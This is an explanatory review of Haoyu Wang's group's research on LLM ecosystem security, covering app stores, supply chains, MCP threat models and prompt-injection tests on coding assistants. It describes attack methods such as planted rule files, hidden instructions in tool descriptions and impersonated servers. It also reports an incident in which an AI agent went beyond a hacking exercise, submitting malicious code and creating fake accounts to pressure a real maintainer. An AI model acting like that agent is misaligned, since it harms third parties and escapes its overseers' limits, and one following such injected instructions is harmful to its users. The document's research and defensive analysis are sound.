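# Haoyu Wang's research on LLM ecosystem security and what it implies for the risks of deployed AI

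## The argument that risk lies in the ecosystem, and the threat models behind it

Haoyu Wang is a professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, China, where he leads the Security PRIDE research group. Since 2023, he and his co-authors have published a series of papers on the security of products built on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. They have studied custom chatbots and the stores that list them, the sites where people download trained models, and the tools and skills that people add to AI agents. The papers support the thesis that much of the risk of a deployed AI product comes from third-party parts and the platforms that distribute them, not only from the model.

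Wang came to LLM ecosystem security from research on mobile phones, and still lists the security, privacy and underground market of the mobile app ecosystem among the group's main projects. In that work, researchers study a whole app market by collecting its listings in bulk and checking them with software. The group later did the same with chatbot stores.

He is corresponding author of most of the ecosystem papers, whose first authors are usually younger colleagues. On the early attack papers he was one name among many. DBLP's *Haoyu Wang 0001*, his entry in a bibliography of computer science, puts him seventh of nine authors on MASTERKEY, a 2024 paper on automated jailbreaking, and he has the same place on a 2023 paper about prompt injection. The thesis is therefore a reading of joint work, not a manifesto of his. (AgentSpec, ProbGuard and SafeClaw-R, three systems for making agents safer,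 come from a namesake at Singapore Management University.)

### The terms, with one example

A programmer who writes code with an AI assistant may want the assistant to save that code to GitHub, a site where developers keep their projects. The programmer searches a registry, which is a public catalogue of add-ons, and installs one advertised as connecting to GitHub. This add-on is an MCP server, a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released in late 2024. Another kind of add-on is the agent skill, an installable package of instructions, scripts and settings that teaches an AI agent a task. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to act as well as answer.

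An LLM app is a custom chatbot that a developer builds for a special purpose by adding instructions, files or outside services to a general model. An LLM app store, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, lists and distributes these apps. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a public site where people download trained models and datasets. The LLM supply chain is everything that goes into a deployed product: infrastructure, data, models, libraries, tools and apps.

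In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions in text from an untrusted source as if they came from the user or developer. For example, a stranger might leave instructions in a comment on the programmer's GitHub project, which the assistant reads through the new tool and follows. The victim is usually the user. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who words a prompt so that the model produces something its safety training should make it refuse.

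Vetting means the checks a platform runs on third-party items before or after it lists them. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, recall is the share of bad items that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A check can have high recall even when most of the items it flags are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 servers in a registry are malicious. A scanner that catches 9 of them and flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones has a recall of 90%, but it also raises about 50 false alarms, so its precision is only about 15%.

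### Why a safe model does not make a safe product

Two papers from 2024 lay out the argument. In *LLM App Store Analysis*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) argued that research had dealt mostly with the technical side of models and had neglected the ecosystem around them. OpenAI's store alone had more than 3 million custom chatbots. In *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) described the ecosystem more broadly. The first author of that paper is Shenao Wang, a member of the same group, and Haoyu Wang is the corresponding author.

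Their map has three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, which consists of computing power, datasets and the software for building models. The middle layer is the foundation model layer, where developers train, test, release and maintain general models. The top layer is applications, from chatbots to agents. They also define the supply chain formally as a system *S* = (*C*, *D*), where *C* is a set of components and *D* is the set of dependencies between them. The components are computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications, and a dependency *d<sub>ij</sub>* is a link along which a problem in *i* can reach *j*. Faulty data can spoil a model trained on it, a flaw in one model can pass to another through merging or further training, and an application can inherit the flaws and biases of the model inside it.

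The notation shows how these links connect. A weakness in computing resources can damage a model during training, and the damage can then spread to every application that uses the model. Wang and colleagues cite a vulnerability that NVIDIA fixed in the management controllers of its DGX A100 servers. An attacker without a password could have run code there and perhaps planted a lasting backdoor in the firmware, with control over the models and training data on the machine. Someone testing a chatbot by reading its answers would have no reason to check those controllers.

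The argument is that companies assemble AI products from parts made by strangers, and each part brings its own flaws. Because many products reuse the same part, one flaw can turn up in all of them. Trust also passes along the chain. The programmer trusts the assistant, the assistant treats the installed server as a legitimate source of tools, and the server's developer relies on libraries maintained by others. If only the model is tested, the rest of the chain goes unchecked. The programmer's assistant may refuse every harmful request and still send a GitHub access token to a malicious server, because passing the token along is a normal part of its job.

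Mobile app stores have long had to deal with cloned apps, fake apps, bought reviews and outside libraries that leak data, and researchers have built detectors for most of these problems. Zhao and colleagues expect all of them in LLM app stores, along with a new difficulty in checking apps. Reviewers can inspect a phone app's code, but an LLM app generates its output during use, so it may pass a check when it is listed and break the store's rules later. Zhao and colleagues also warn about the outside services that developers connect to their apps, because a breach at one can expose users who may never have heard of it.

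That last risk fits the formal map loosely, because none of the nine dependencies in the supply-chain agenda runs from one application to another, or from a tool that a user adds after release, such as the programmer's GitHub server. The agenda's general definition could include such a tool, but its examples mostly concern what goes into a product before anyone uses it. The group's later work on MCP is largely about what users and agents add once a product is in use.

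### Where the known flaws sit

Researchers outside the group criticized this sort of work for offering little evidence. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) includes a paper by Wang and co-authors among studies it calls "largely conceptual", and *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) says that earlier supply-chain studies give high-level overviews without closely analyzing real vulnerabilities. The criticism is fair to the two agendas, which argue from examples, but less so to the group as a whole, which had begun quantitative work by then.

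Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 529 known vulnerabilities in 75 projects for *SoK*, a "systematisation of knowledge" that they wrote with the security laboratory of the Chinese company 360. (According to Shenao Wang's *Publications*, the study appeared at a conference in 2026 under a new title.) They placed 50.3% of the vulnerabilities in the application layer and 42.7% in the model layer, leaving about 7% for the data layer. All of these are software faults, so the model-layer vulnerabilities are defects in the code around models, not bad answers from them. Ordinary software flaws made up 81.5% of the total, and the other 18.5% were specific to LLMs.

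This both supports and qualifies the thesis. It supports the claim that a great deal can go wrong without any failure of the model's safety training. The paper opens with a related complaint, that research had concentrated on jailbreaks, backdoors and similar attacks and had neglected the underlying software. But if four in five flaws are of a familiar kind, then much of the ecosystem's risk comes from ordinary insecure software in a new and fast-growing market, and much of the remedy is already known, starting with patches.

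Each layer's share of the known vulnerabilities reflects where people have looked as well as where the danger is, since a vulnerability becomes known when someone looks for it and reports it. Problems in the data layer are probably the most undercounted, because a poisoned dataset is less likely than a faulty program to appear in a public record of software flaws.

The study's other figure is harder to dismiss because it concerns systems in actual use. Known vulnerabilities affected 45.6% of the 63,243 services that the researchers could reach over the internet. Attackers could try to exploit these services, though they have not necessarily broken into them. The figure suggests that fixes arrive slowly or not at all.

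A companion study from the group defined the supply chain more narrowly, as open-source components only. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) started from 54,393 packages in the main public collections for Python and JavaScript, kept the 13,486 related to LLMs, and found 180 distinct vulnerabilities that directly affected them. The two studies' totals don't conflict, because they defined the supply chain differently.

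OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, shares the concern and made supply chains the third entry in its 2025 list for LLM applications. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025) mentions a vulnerable Python library behind OpenAI's first data breach, a malicious package that model developers downloaded as part of PyTorch (a standard toolkit for building models), and attacks on Ray, a framework that many vendors use to run their AI infrastructure. All three are attacks on ordinary software underlying AI products.

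### How the MCP threat model works

MCP is too new to have many known flaws on record, so counting them reveals little about its risks. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the group therefore wrote a threat model, a structured list of who might attack, at what point and to what effect. The October 2025 revision is much fuller than the first version from that spring and divides a server's life into four phases instead of three.

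MCP has three main parts. The *host* is the AI application a person uses, such as the programmer's assistant. The *client* is a component inside the host that communicates with servers. The *server* is the add-on, and it can offer tools (actions such as saving code), resources (data to read) and prompts (ready-made templates). When the client connects to a server, it requests a list of what the server offers. The model's choice of tool then depends heavily on the names and descriptions in that list, which the server's developer wrote.

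Hou and colleagues divide a server's life into four phases with four activities each, and trace sixteen threats to the phase where each begins.

| Phase | Activities | Threats that begin there |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Naming and describing the server; declaring its capabilities; writing the code; defining commands for users | Imitated server names; clashing tool names; descriptions that push a model to prefer a tool; hidden instructions in descriptions; servers that turn malicious after winning trust; tools that interfere with another server's tools; backdoors in the code |
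| Deployment | Release; installation; setting up the environment; registering tools with the host | Tampered installers |
| Operation | Interpreting requests; fetching outside data; running tools; managing sessions | Prompt injection through fetched data; theft of credentials; escape from isolation; harmless tools combined to a harmful end; unauthorised access |
| Maintenance | Updates; configuration changes; audits of access; audits of logs | Return of vulnerable versions; permissions that outlive an update; settings that drift away from a secure baseline |

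They also sort the threats by who is behind them. Malicious developers account for seven, outside attackers for two and malicious users for four. The remaining three are "security flaws", which they count as a fourth attacker type even though these threats can start from neglect, without an attacker. Sorting by origin helps defenders decide when to look for a threat. A developer can hide an instruction in a tool's description long before someone uses the tool and the instruction does its damage. A defender who watches only the moment of use misses the easier chance to catch it.

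The clearest case is an imitated name. An attacker publishes a server whose name and description closely resemble those of a trusted one, and public directories may list both. A programmer chooses between them by name and description, or installs both and lets the assistant choose on the same basis. Suppose the programmer asks the assistant to save some code, and the assistant calls the impostor's tool. The tool saves the code, but it also sends the programmer's access token and project data to the attacker. Because the task succeeded, nothing prompts the programmer to look further.

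Attackers have long used lookalike names in software package registries. Hou and colleagues argue that MCP makes the problem worse because a person normally decides which package to install, while an AI application may pick a server during a task with nobody watching. To show this, they built two servers named github-mcp and mcp-github. The application chose between them based only on their names and descriptions, with no step to verify either.

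Old permissions can survive a server update without any trickery by an attacker. Suppose a user or administrator grants an MCP server access to a service, and the server stores a credential for it. The administrator later revokes the credential or narrows what it allows, and the server receives an update. If the server loads the new code without closing open sessions and rereading its credentials, the old permission still works. Anyone who holds it, such as a former employee or a thief, keeps access that has ended according to the records. Wang and colleagues consider MCP servers prone to this because many keep connections open for long periods and share credentials across tools. They give no worked example from MCP for this threat and rely on precedents from cloud computing, including a 2022 demonstration that an attacker could keep administrator-level access to Microsoft's Azure directory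 service by misusing certificates. These precedents make the threat plausible but don't show that any particular MCP server has the fault.

The list also shows the limits of the thesis that risk lies in the ecosystem. At least four of the sixteen threats work only if planted text changes what the model does: the self-promoting description, the hidden instruction, the tool that interferes with its neighbours, and prompt injection through fetched data. A model that reliably distinguished information from instructions would blunt most of these, so the weakness lies partly in the model. A backdoor in a server's code, by contrast, steals the same token whichever model calls the server. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a separate review of MCP security, notes that "what the model understands can be as dangerous as what the code executes." The group's work should not be read as moving the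 blame from models to platforms, because in a product with tools the two kinds of failure make each other worse.

### What a threat model can and cannot show

A threat model can establish that an attack is possible and trace the steps it would take. Hou and colleagues also built demonstration servers for the risks they list and connected them to their own host program in an isolated environment. They say their aim was to show that the attacks are feasible, and they leave success rates and differences between models for later work. They did not test any deployed servers. A test in which one assistant chooses one impostor shows that this can happen, but not how often.

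They did sample one server directory, MCP.so, which had 16,592 listings in September 2025 and has no formal check on security or identity. Of 300 servers chosen at random, 30 had nothing to do with the protocol, despite "MCP" in their titles, and 18 were unfinished or unavailable, so about one in six of the sampled listings was useless. This suggests that such directories are loosely run, and an impostor would plainly have little trouble getting in, but the researchers were not looking for malicious servers and give no rate for them.

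Agreement between threat models does not supply the missing rates either. *Systematization of Knowledge* also names server impersonation and insecure update paths as dangers. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) groups supply-chain and lifecycle failures into one category, with others for session security, privilege design and poor logging. The overlap between independent lists is reassuring, since a danger that only one team could see would be suspect, but the lists all start from the same protocol. One list's sixteen entries and another's single broad heading reflect different ways of dividing the dangers, not measurements of them.

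*MCP-DPT* (2026) raises a more practical objection. It compares six works on MCP security and finds that none arranges threats by where a defence has to act. Most such studies list attacks or measure how often they succeed, without settling which component is responsible for stopping them. This objection applies only partly to Hou and colleagues. Their table of threats gives origins and consequences but no responsible party, while their text proposes remedies for each threat and each phase of a server's life. To counter imitated names, they propose signed records that tie a name to a verified publisher, some authority over who may use which name, host applications that display the publisher, and continuous monitoring for lookalikes. Each of these would help the programmer with the false GitHub server, but different parties would have to carry them out, and their paper does not specify which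 of them has to act when the others have not.

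## Tests of attacks on applications and coding assistants

Attack tests go further than threat models because researchers run the attack on real products and count how often it works. In June 2023, Wang took part in one such test, reported in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tried to make 36 commercial applications, including writing assistants, chatbots and business analysis tools, follow instructions that their developers had not intended, and succeeded with 31 of them. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, including Notion, whose note-taking and document service had more than 20 million users.

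In an application of this kind, the developer writes a fixed prompt with a gap for the user's text, and the model receives the two as one continuous text. The model has to infer from the wording which part is an instruction and which is material to work on, so it may obey user text that is worded as an instruction. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, by passing commands and data separately, but language models offer no equally firm separation.

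When Liu and colleagues tried existing attacks on ten of the applications, they had partial success with only two. Some applications treated whatever the user typed as data to analyse, some required a fixed format, and some cut off slow answers. The researchers then built a tool, HouYi, that infers an application's purpose from its replies, writes an attack to suit it, and revises the attack after each failure. HouYi is therefore an early example of an adaptive attack, one that the attacker adjusts to the defence. The researchers also tested it against six common defences, such as enclosing the user's text in tags or asking a second model to screen it. HouYi got past all six, but they give no success rates for these tests.

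The count of 31 vulnerable applications out of 36 includes any application where at least one of five goals succeeded, and one goal was to make it write a short sorting program, which is hardly a breach in a general chatbot. More tellingly, 13 applications printed what looked like their developers' hidden instructions. The makers of Writesonic, a writing assistant, confirmed that its instructions had leaked. The attacker in all these tests was the application's own user, so the loss fell on the developer, since an attacker could copy the product or run up the developer's computing bill. Of the five applications that resisted the attacks, three used specialised models and one processed the model's output heavily before showing it. Design choices made for other reasons seem to have protected them.

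In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described *indirect* prompt injection, an attack on the application's users, in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker leaves instructions where the application will read them, such as on a web page, in an email or in a code repository, without ever using the application. They showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat, when open beside a web page, would follow text on the page that a human reader could not see. A programmer whose assistant reads a stranger's comment on GitHub faces the same attack. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks and classified the threats but did not report success rates.

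*MasterKey* (2023), a jailbreaking paper that Wang co-authored, describes an automated way to generate prompts that got past the safety rules of ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat and Ernie. These jailbreaks succeed when the model fails to refuse a request. Better refusals do little to prevent indirect injection, which succeeds when the application trusts a request from the wrong source.

### Assistants that can run commands

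By 2025, developers were giving AI systems access to their own computers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested two popular coding assistants, Cursor (version 1.2.2) and GitHub Copilot (version 1.102). Wang is again a co-author. (The first author is Yue Liu, while Yi Liu led the 2023 study.)

The researchers planted malicious requests in rule files, which developers download to tell an assistant how to write code in a given language or framework. In each test, they opened a real software project with a rule file containing one such request, asked the assistant to reorganise the code, and logged every command the assistant ran for up to three minutes. They adapted 314 requests from an open library of tests for security software. The requests covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

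Across 2,826 tests, the attacks succeeded often. In Cursor's automatic mode, where the product picks the model, success rates on five projects ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. On one of those projects the researchers also compared products and models:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen automatically | 83.4% | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) | 41.1% |

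The table bears on the thesis that risk lies outside the model. Claude 4 Sonnet obeyed the planted text about 17 percentage points more often in Cursor than in Copilot, and for Gemini the gap was over 30 points. With 314 attacks in each cell, chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, so something in the product around the model makes a large difference. The model matters too, since Copilot obeyed the planted text 11 points less often with Gemini than with Claude.

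Several choices raised the success rates. Liu and colleagues set both products to run commands without asking the developer, which they defend as common practice. They counted an attack as successful once the assistant ran the target command, even if the command did not finish its job, although a manual check found that 89.6% of the successes did finish. Some of the commands were also mild. One only lists the computer's environment variables, which developers do routinely, although those variables can contain passwords. The wording of the planted text also made a large difference. In a side test with 20 requests, one phrasing never succeeded and another succeeded once, while others succeeded at least 15 times. However, the researchers made little effort to disguise their requests, and a determined attacker would do more.

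The same planted sentence does more harm in a coding assistant than in a chatbot because the assistant acts with the developer's own privileges. It can read private files, create user accounts or send data away before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot produces a bad answer that the user can read and discard. The assistant can also work out details of the machine that the attacker doesn't know. When asked to find cloud credentials, Cursor searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the folders where people usually keep them. Conventional malware would have needed a script written for that machine.

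Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this argument at greater length in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*. They report no new tests but list flaws found in shipped products. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, a poisoned configuration file could run code before the developer was asked whether to trust the project. This weakens the defence that a careful developer would have kept automatic approval off.

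### Newer products, and limits on what an agent may do

The 2025 percentages come from software that is now well out of date, so they are a poor guide to how often today's assistants would follow the same text. The underlying weakness remains, however. In tests for *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026), planted code repositories worked against all six coding assistants tried: Cursor, its command-line version, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat and Cline. No assistant refused because of what the planted text contained, even when it was openly addressed to AI agents and included an instruction to run a command. Once an assistant had copied the repository, it trusted the attacker's files as it would any other project code.

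Other researchers have independently tested attacks through MCP too. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description on seven AI applications that connect to MCP servers. Hou and colleagues had listed this threat but shown it only in their own demonstration setting. Five of the seven applications did not check the descriptions that servers sent them. Some asked the user to approve each action but displayed the details in a narrow box. The user had to scroll sideways to see what the tool would send, which a programmer who approves dozens of such requests a day will probably not do.

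Six of the seven applications ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but differed in how well they resisted attacks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their design supports only the weaker claim that the application matters, because they hardly varied the model. They also cite an earlier benchmark, MCPTox, which tested 20 agents on 1,312 malicious cases. Attacks on the most vulnerable agent succeeded in 72.8% of cases, and every agent refused fewer than 3%.

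Defences that rely on recognising malicious instructions are at a disadvantage because the attacker can keep rephrasing, as HouYi did automatically in 2023. The alternative is to restrict what the agent can do, whatever it reads. If the programmer's assistant holds a token that can change only one project, a successful injection can damage only that project.

Such limits help only if they cover every route to the same result. To see whether blocking the command line would be enough, Liu and colleagues reworded their planted text to make the assistant write the command into the project's source code. The malicious code appeared there in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), ready to run the next time the developer started the program. Liu and colleagues also note in their 2026 article that Cursor, before version 2.3, ran some built-in commands even when the developer's list of permitted commands was empty.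 Tighter limits also make an assistant less useful, because it cannot test the code it writes if it cannot run commands.

### An attack without an attacker

Every test so far assumes a malicious outsider. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case that involved no such attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which several models had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse. In 10 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

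In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task, and nobody had injected anything into it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not accept the faulty prompt as a full explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

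The follow-up investigation suggests that the setting alone does not explain the attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model resumed from, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

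Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would hurt real people. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested, so it is unclear what it would do when it didn't suspect a test.

The thesis does not cover this case, because the model would still have chosen the attack if AISI had vetted every library, server and rule file in its system. The idea of a supply chain does explain how the harm would have spread, since Mythos 5 was trying to become the malicious third party in somebody else's. It also explains how a maintainer stopped the attack, by checking a stranger's code before accepting it. Limits on permissions would have helped here as much as they do against injection, because they do not depend on why an agent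 misbehaves. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access in its tests each time.

### From success rates to frequency

How often agents misbehave in this way depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, which found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Neither figure is a rate for products in ordinary use, because AISI's exercise was unusually permissive and the model could not reach the internet in most of Anthropic's transcripts.

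The injection tests also don't measure how often developers encounter poisoned files. The 84% for Cursor is the share of attacks that worked on one version, in its most permissive setting, after a developer had imported a poisoned file. Suppose developers import 100,000 rule files. If one in 10,000 is poisoned, an 84% success rate means about 8 compromised computers, and if one in 100 is poisoned, it means 840. Estimating the real share would require checking the places where developers get these files and counting the poisoned ones.

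## Counts of harmful apps and models in stores and hubs

Wang's group has counted harmful apps in chatbot stores and harmful models on a model hub, where researchers can collect listings in bulk. For the largest count, *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2025), Hou, Zhao and Wang collected 786,036 LLM apps over five months from six stores: OpenAI's GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Cici and Character.AI. The study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the field's main conferences.

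Hou and colleagues sorted their concerns into three layers. Apps with "abusive potential" might mislead users or take too much of their data, apps with "malicious intent" have harmful content in their instructions, and apps with "backdoors" carry out harmful tasks when asked. An app's instructions work much like source code, and most developers keep them private. The researchers obtained the instructions for 57,317 apps, partly from public pages and partly by getting GPT Store apps to reveal them.

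For the first layer, a small open model, Llama3-8B, compared each app's public description with its instructions. It scored 44,549 apps from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match), and 15,414 of them (34.6%) fell below 0.6, which the study counts as misleading. Some descriptions were plainly misleading. One app called itself "the most secure AI source" while its instructions contained code for spreading viruses. Others look like carelessness, such as a book-summary app whose only instruction was "hello". Hou and colleagues put the false positive rate of this check at about 7%.

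They also report that 1,366 apps collected sensitive data through outside services in ways that the privacy policies did not cover. This check compared the data types named in each service's technical description with those in the policy. The service with the most data types missing from the policy belongs to the US National Park Service, and one of them is "passport". That may well refer to the souvenir passports that visitors get stamped at parks, so some of these findings probably need rechecking.

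### What "malicious intent" measured

For the second layer, Hou and colleagues checked the instructions in two ways. Llama3-8B scored each text from 0 to 1 on 14 categories of harmful content, including hate, sexual content, violence, profanity and gambling, and flagged an app if its scores totaled at least 0.6. Separately, a program searched for any of 31,783 "toxic" words in eight languages and flagged apps with two or more. Both methods flagged 15,996 apps, which the study counts as having malicious intent.

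That is 27.9% of the apps whose instructions the researchers could read, but only 2% of all the apps they collected. The 2% figure underestimates the share in the stores because it counts every app with unread instructions as harmless. The 27.9% figure has a different problem, which appears when the results are separated by store.

| Store | Apps collected | Apps with readable instructions | Share of those flagged |
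|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.19% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.28% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.32% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | could not be checked |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.78% |

FlowGPT supplied 4% of the apps collected but 44% of those with readable instructions, because it lets developers publish their instructions. It also supplied 13,562 of the 15,996 flagged apps. Without FlowGPT, the overall rate falls from 27.9% to about 7.5%. The researchers found the Character.AI apps by searching for 232 keywords from their own toxic dictionary, so that figure does not represent the store as a whole. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the high result.

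The label "malicious intent" is also much stronger than the test behind it justifies. The categories with the most flagged apps were sexual content, violence and profanity, and the 15 most common dictionary words included "love", "fight", "power" and "intimate". Both detectors could easily flag a romantic or violent role-play character that doesn't deceive or attack anyone. FlowGPT allowed adult content as long as developers labelled it. Of its apps with that label and public instructions, 77.86% were flagged, or about 8,900 apps. These made up more than half of all the apps classed as having "malicious intent".

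Hou and colleagues chose the categories from the stores' own policies and OpenAI's moderation rules, and counted an app only when both a language model and a dictionary flagged it. The language model was meant to take context into account, so that an instruction such as "Don't output violent content" would not count against an app. In a manual check of 374 randomly sampled results, the combined detector was right 92.51% of the time. Alone, the language model had a false positive rate of 12.43% and the dictionary 14.29%. This is good evidence that the flagged texts contain the kind of content the study was looking for, but it doesn't settle whether that content is malicious, because the checkers applied the study's own definition.

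Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the six stores may not represent the whole market, that some stores disclose much less than others, and that predefined criteria may miss nuances. They also did not test the detector against developers who disguise their wording.

The researchers could download only 559 of the 192,714 files that developers had attached to GPT Store apps, and they report malicious content in 198 of the 559. This is weak evidence of malware, because the downloaded files were all plain data tables and the check again relied partly on the toxic dictionary. They also found that a developer's bad reputation was a poor predictor of malicious apps. Security scanners had marked 677 of the developers' web domains as malicious or suspicious, but only 106 of the 4,264 apps from those domains were flagged for malicious intent.

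### The 616 apps that carried out harmful tasks

The third layer comes closest to a test of behaviour. Hou and colleagues took the 31,494 apps that either detector had flagged, searched them for keywords about five kinds of attack, and sent test requests to the apps that matched. Of these, 616 complied: 198 wrote malware, 172 helped to overload a server, 171 produced disinformation, 47 helped to steal data and 28 wrote phishing messages. The researchers ran the generated code in a closed environment to see whether it worked. They don't report how many apps received the requests, so the success rate is unknown.

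The published paper calls these 616 apps "backdoored", whereas Hou and colleagues' 2024 preprint described them as having "exploitable vulnerabilities". Neither term fits very well. A backdoor normally lets an attacker in without the owner's knowledge, but here a user openly asks for malware and receives it, and the victim would be a third party.

The study reports no comparison between the 616 apps and their underlying models. The researchers used ordinary requests with no jailbreak, and they take the apps' compliance as a sign of a weakness in the apps. But one sample request was for a phishing email posing as a company's IT department and asking staff to update their passwords. A general model of 2024 might have written that too, in which case the store did not add to the danger. Hou and colleagues recognise that poor safety training in the underlying model can explain some misuse, but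 say they did not explore this in depth.

*Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, supplies part of the missing comparison. It examined what happens when an app can do more than its stated purpose. Its GPT Store listings came from a dataset that Wang's group had published, but the researchers ran their own tests. They tried 199 of the most popular apps on the GPT Store, Coze, Poe and Baidu's AgentBuilder, and 144 performed tasks from at least 15 categories. As in the HouYi tests, the developer bears most of the loss. When the researchers used jailbreak techniques, 178 of the 199 apps completed at least one malicious task.

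Seventeen apps carried out malicious requests with no jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues suspected that careless instructions were disabling the model's safeguards. They built test apps and confirmed that a line such as "do not refuse any user request" could do this. They also gave apps on each platform the same instructions with and without explicit limits. The limits cut the number of out-of-scope tasks the apps performed by 5.3% to 80%, depending on the platform and model. The largest drop was on AgentBuilder, where an app went from performing 15 of 21 types of out-of-scope task to 3.

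These experiments support the thesis better than the 616 apps do, because they show that a developer's text can make the same model more or less safe. The weakness is also common, as 43.41% of 11,176 AgentBuilder apps with public instructions set no limits on what the app should do. But the model matters too, since the same limits were much less effective on one of Poe's models than on AgentBuilder's.

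Zhang and colleagues' results also show that counts based on text can be misleading. Hou and colleagues found no apps with malicious intent on Coze, where they could read few instructions. But of the 17 apps that obeyed plain malicious requests in Zhang and colleagues' study, 13 were on Coze and four were on Poe. None of the 50 GPT Store apps obeyed such requests.

### What happened after the reports

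Hou and colleagues reported 2,587 potentially problematic apps to the GPT Store, and 1,643 of them (64%) were gone by the time the team submitted the paper. By comparison, only 5,462 of the full set of 786,036 apps (under 1%) disappeared during the five-month collection. The gap strongly suggests that OpenAI acted on the reports, but it doesn't confirm the researchers' labels, because the paper gives no reasons for the individual removals. Only about 730 GPT Store apps were in the "malicious intent" group, so most of the 2,587 must have been reported for other reasons.

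The removals also suggest that these apps had stayed up until someone outside the company pointed them out. The researchers tested this by publishing an app on the GPT Store that looked like a task manager but had a list of phishing sites hidden in its files. The app helped ordinary users with their tasks, but anyone who typed "I am admin" could retrieve the phishing addresses. The researchers did the same with a note-taking app on FlowGPT and deleted both apps after the experiment.

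In July 2024, FlowGPT stopped letting developers make apps that only selected users could see, which closed one route for sharing harmful material privately. Zhang and colleagues found that growth was slowing on the GPT Store and AgentBuilder, while Coze was still expanding quickly. Their data end in April 2024 for the GPT Store and in September 2024 for the others, and the models behind the apps have improved a great deal since, so the percentages here describe the stores' early period.

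### Imitation apps

The threat model for MCP servers included lookalike names, which the group has counted in chatbot stores. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024) define squatting as using another app's name or a slight variation on it, and cloning as copying what the app does. To find squatting apps, they adapted a tool for phone apps that generates likely variations on a popular name, for example by adding "pro" or an emoji, and searches the store for them. To find clones, they compared apps' descriptions and instructions. They counted 3,509 squatting apps and 9,575 clones across six stores.

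Many of the matches could be coincidental, since the names with the most duplicates included "Translator" and "Logo Creator", which two developers could easily choose independently. Xie and colleagues filtered out some common names but acknowledge that accidental matches remain. The clone search finds groups of apps with matching text, so its total may include originals as well as copies.

The researchers inspected a sample of imitators by hand to see how many were harmful. In the preprint, 65 of 347 squatting apps (18.7%) and 18 of 370 clones (4.9%) behaved maliciously. The abstract of the version that Xie and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2025 nearly reverses these figures, with 4.7% for squatting apps and 18.4% for clones. It also raises the number of clones to 13,325. Because the two versions conflict, it is unclear which kind of imitator is more often malicious.

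"Malicious" is again a broad term. Both abstracts mention phishing, malware and forced advertising, but the preprint's detailed results mostly concern sexual, violent or illegal content. The sample included about one squatting app that linked to an unknown website, which raised a suspicion of phishing, and about three clones that made fraudulent promises of easy winnings. The preprint describes no case of malware.

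### Model files that run code

The evidence from model hubs is firmer, because a program that steals passwords is malicious under any sensible definition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, searched Hugging Face for such programs. (The first author is Jian Zhao, while Yanjie Zhao led the group's 2024 agenda for app stores.)

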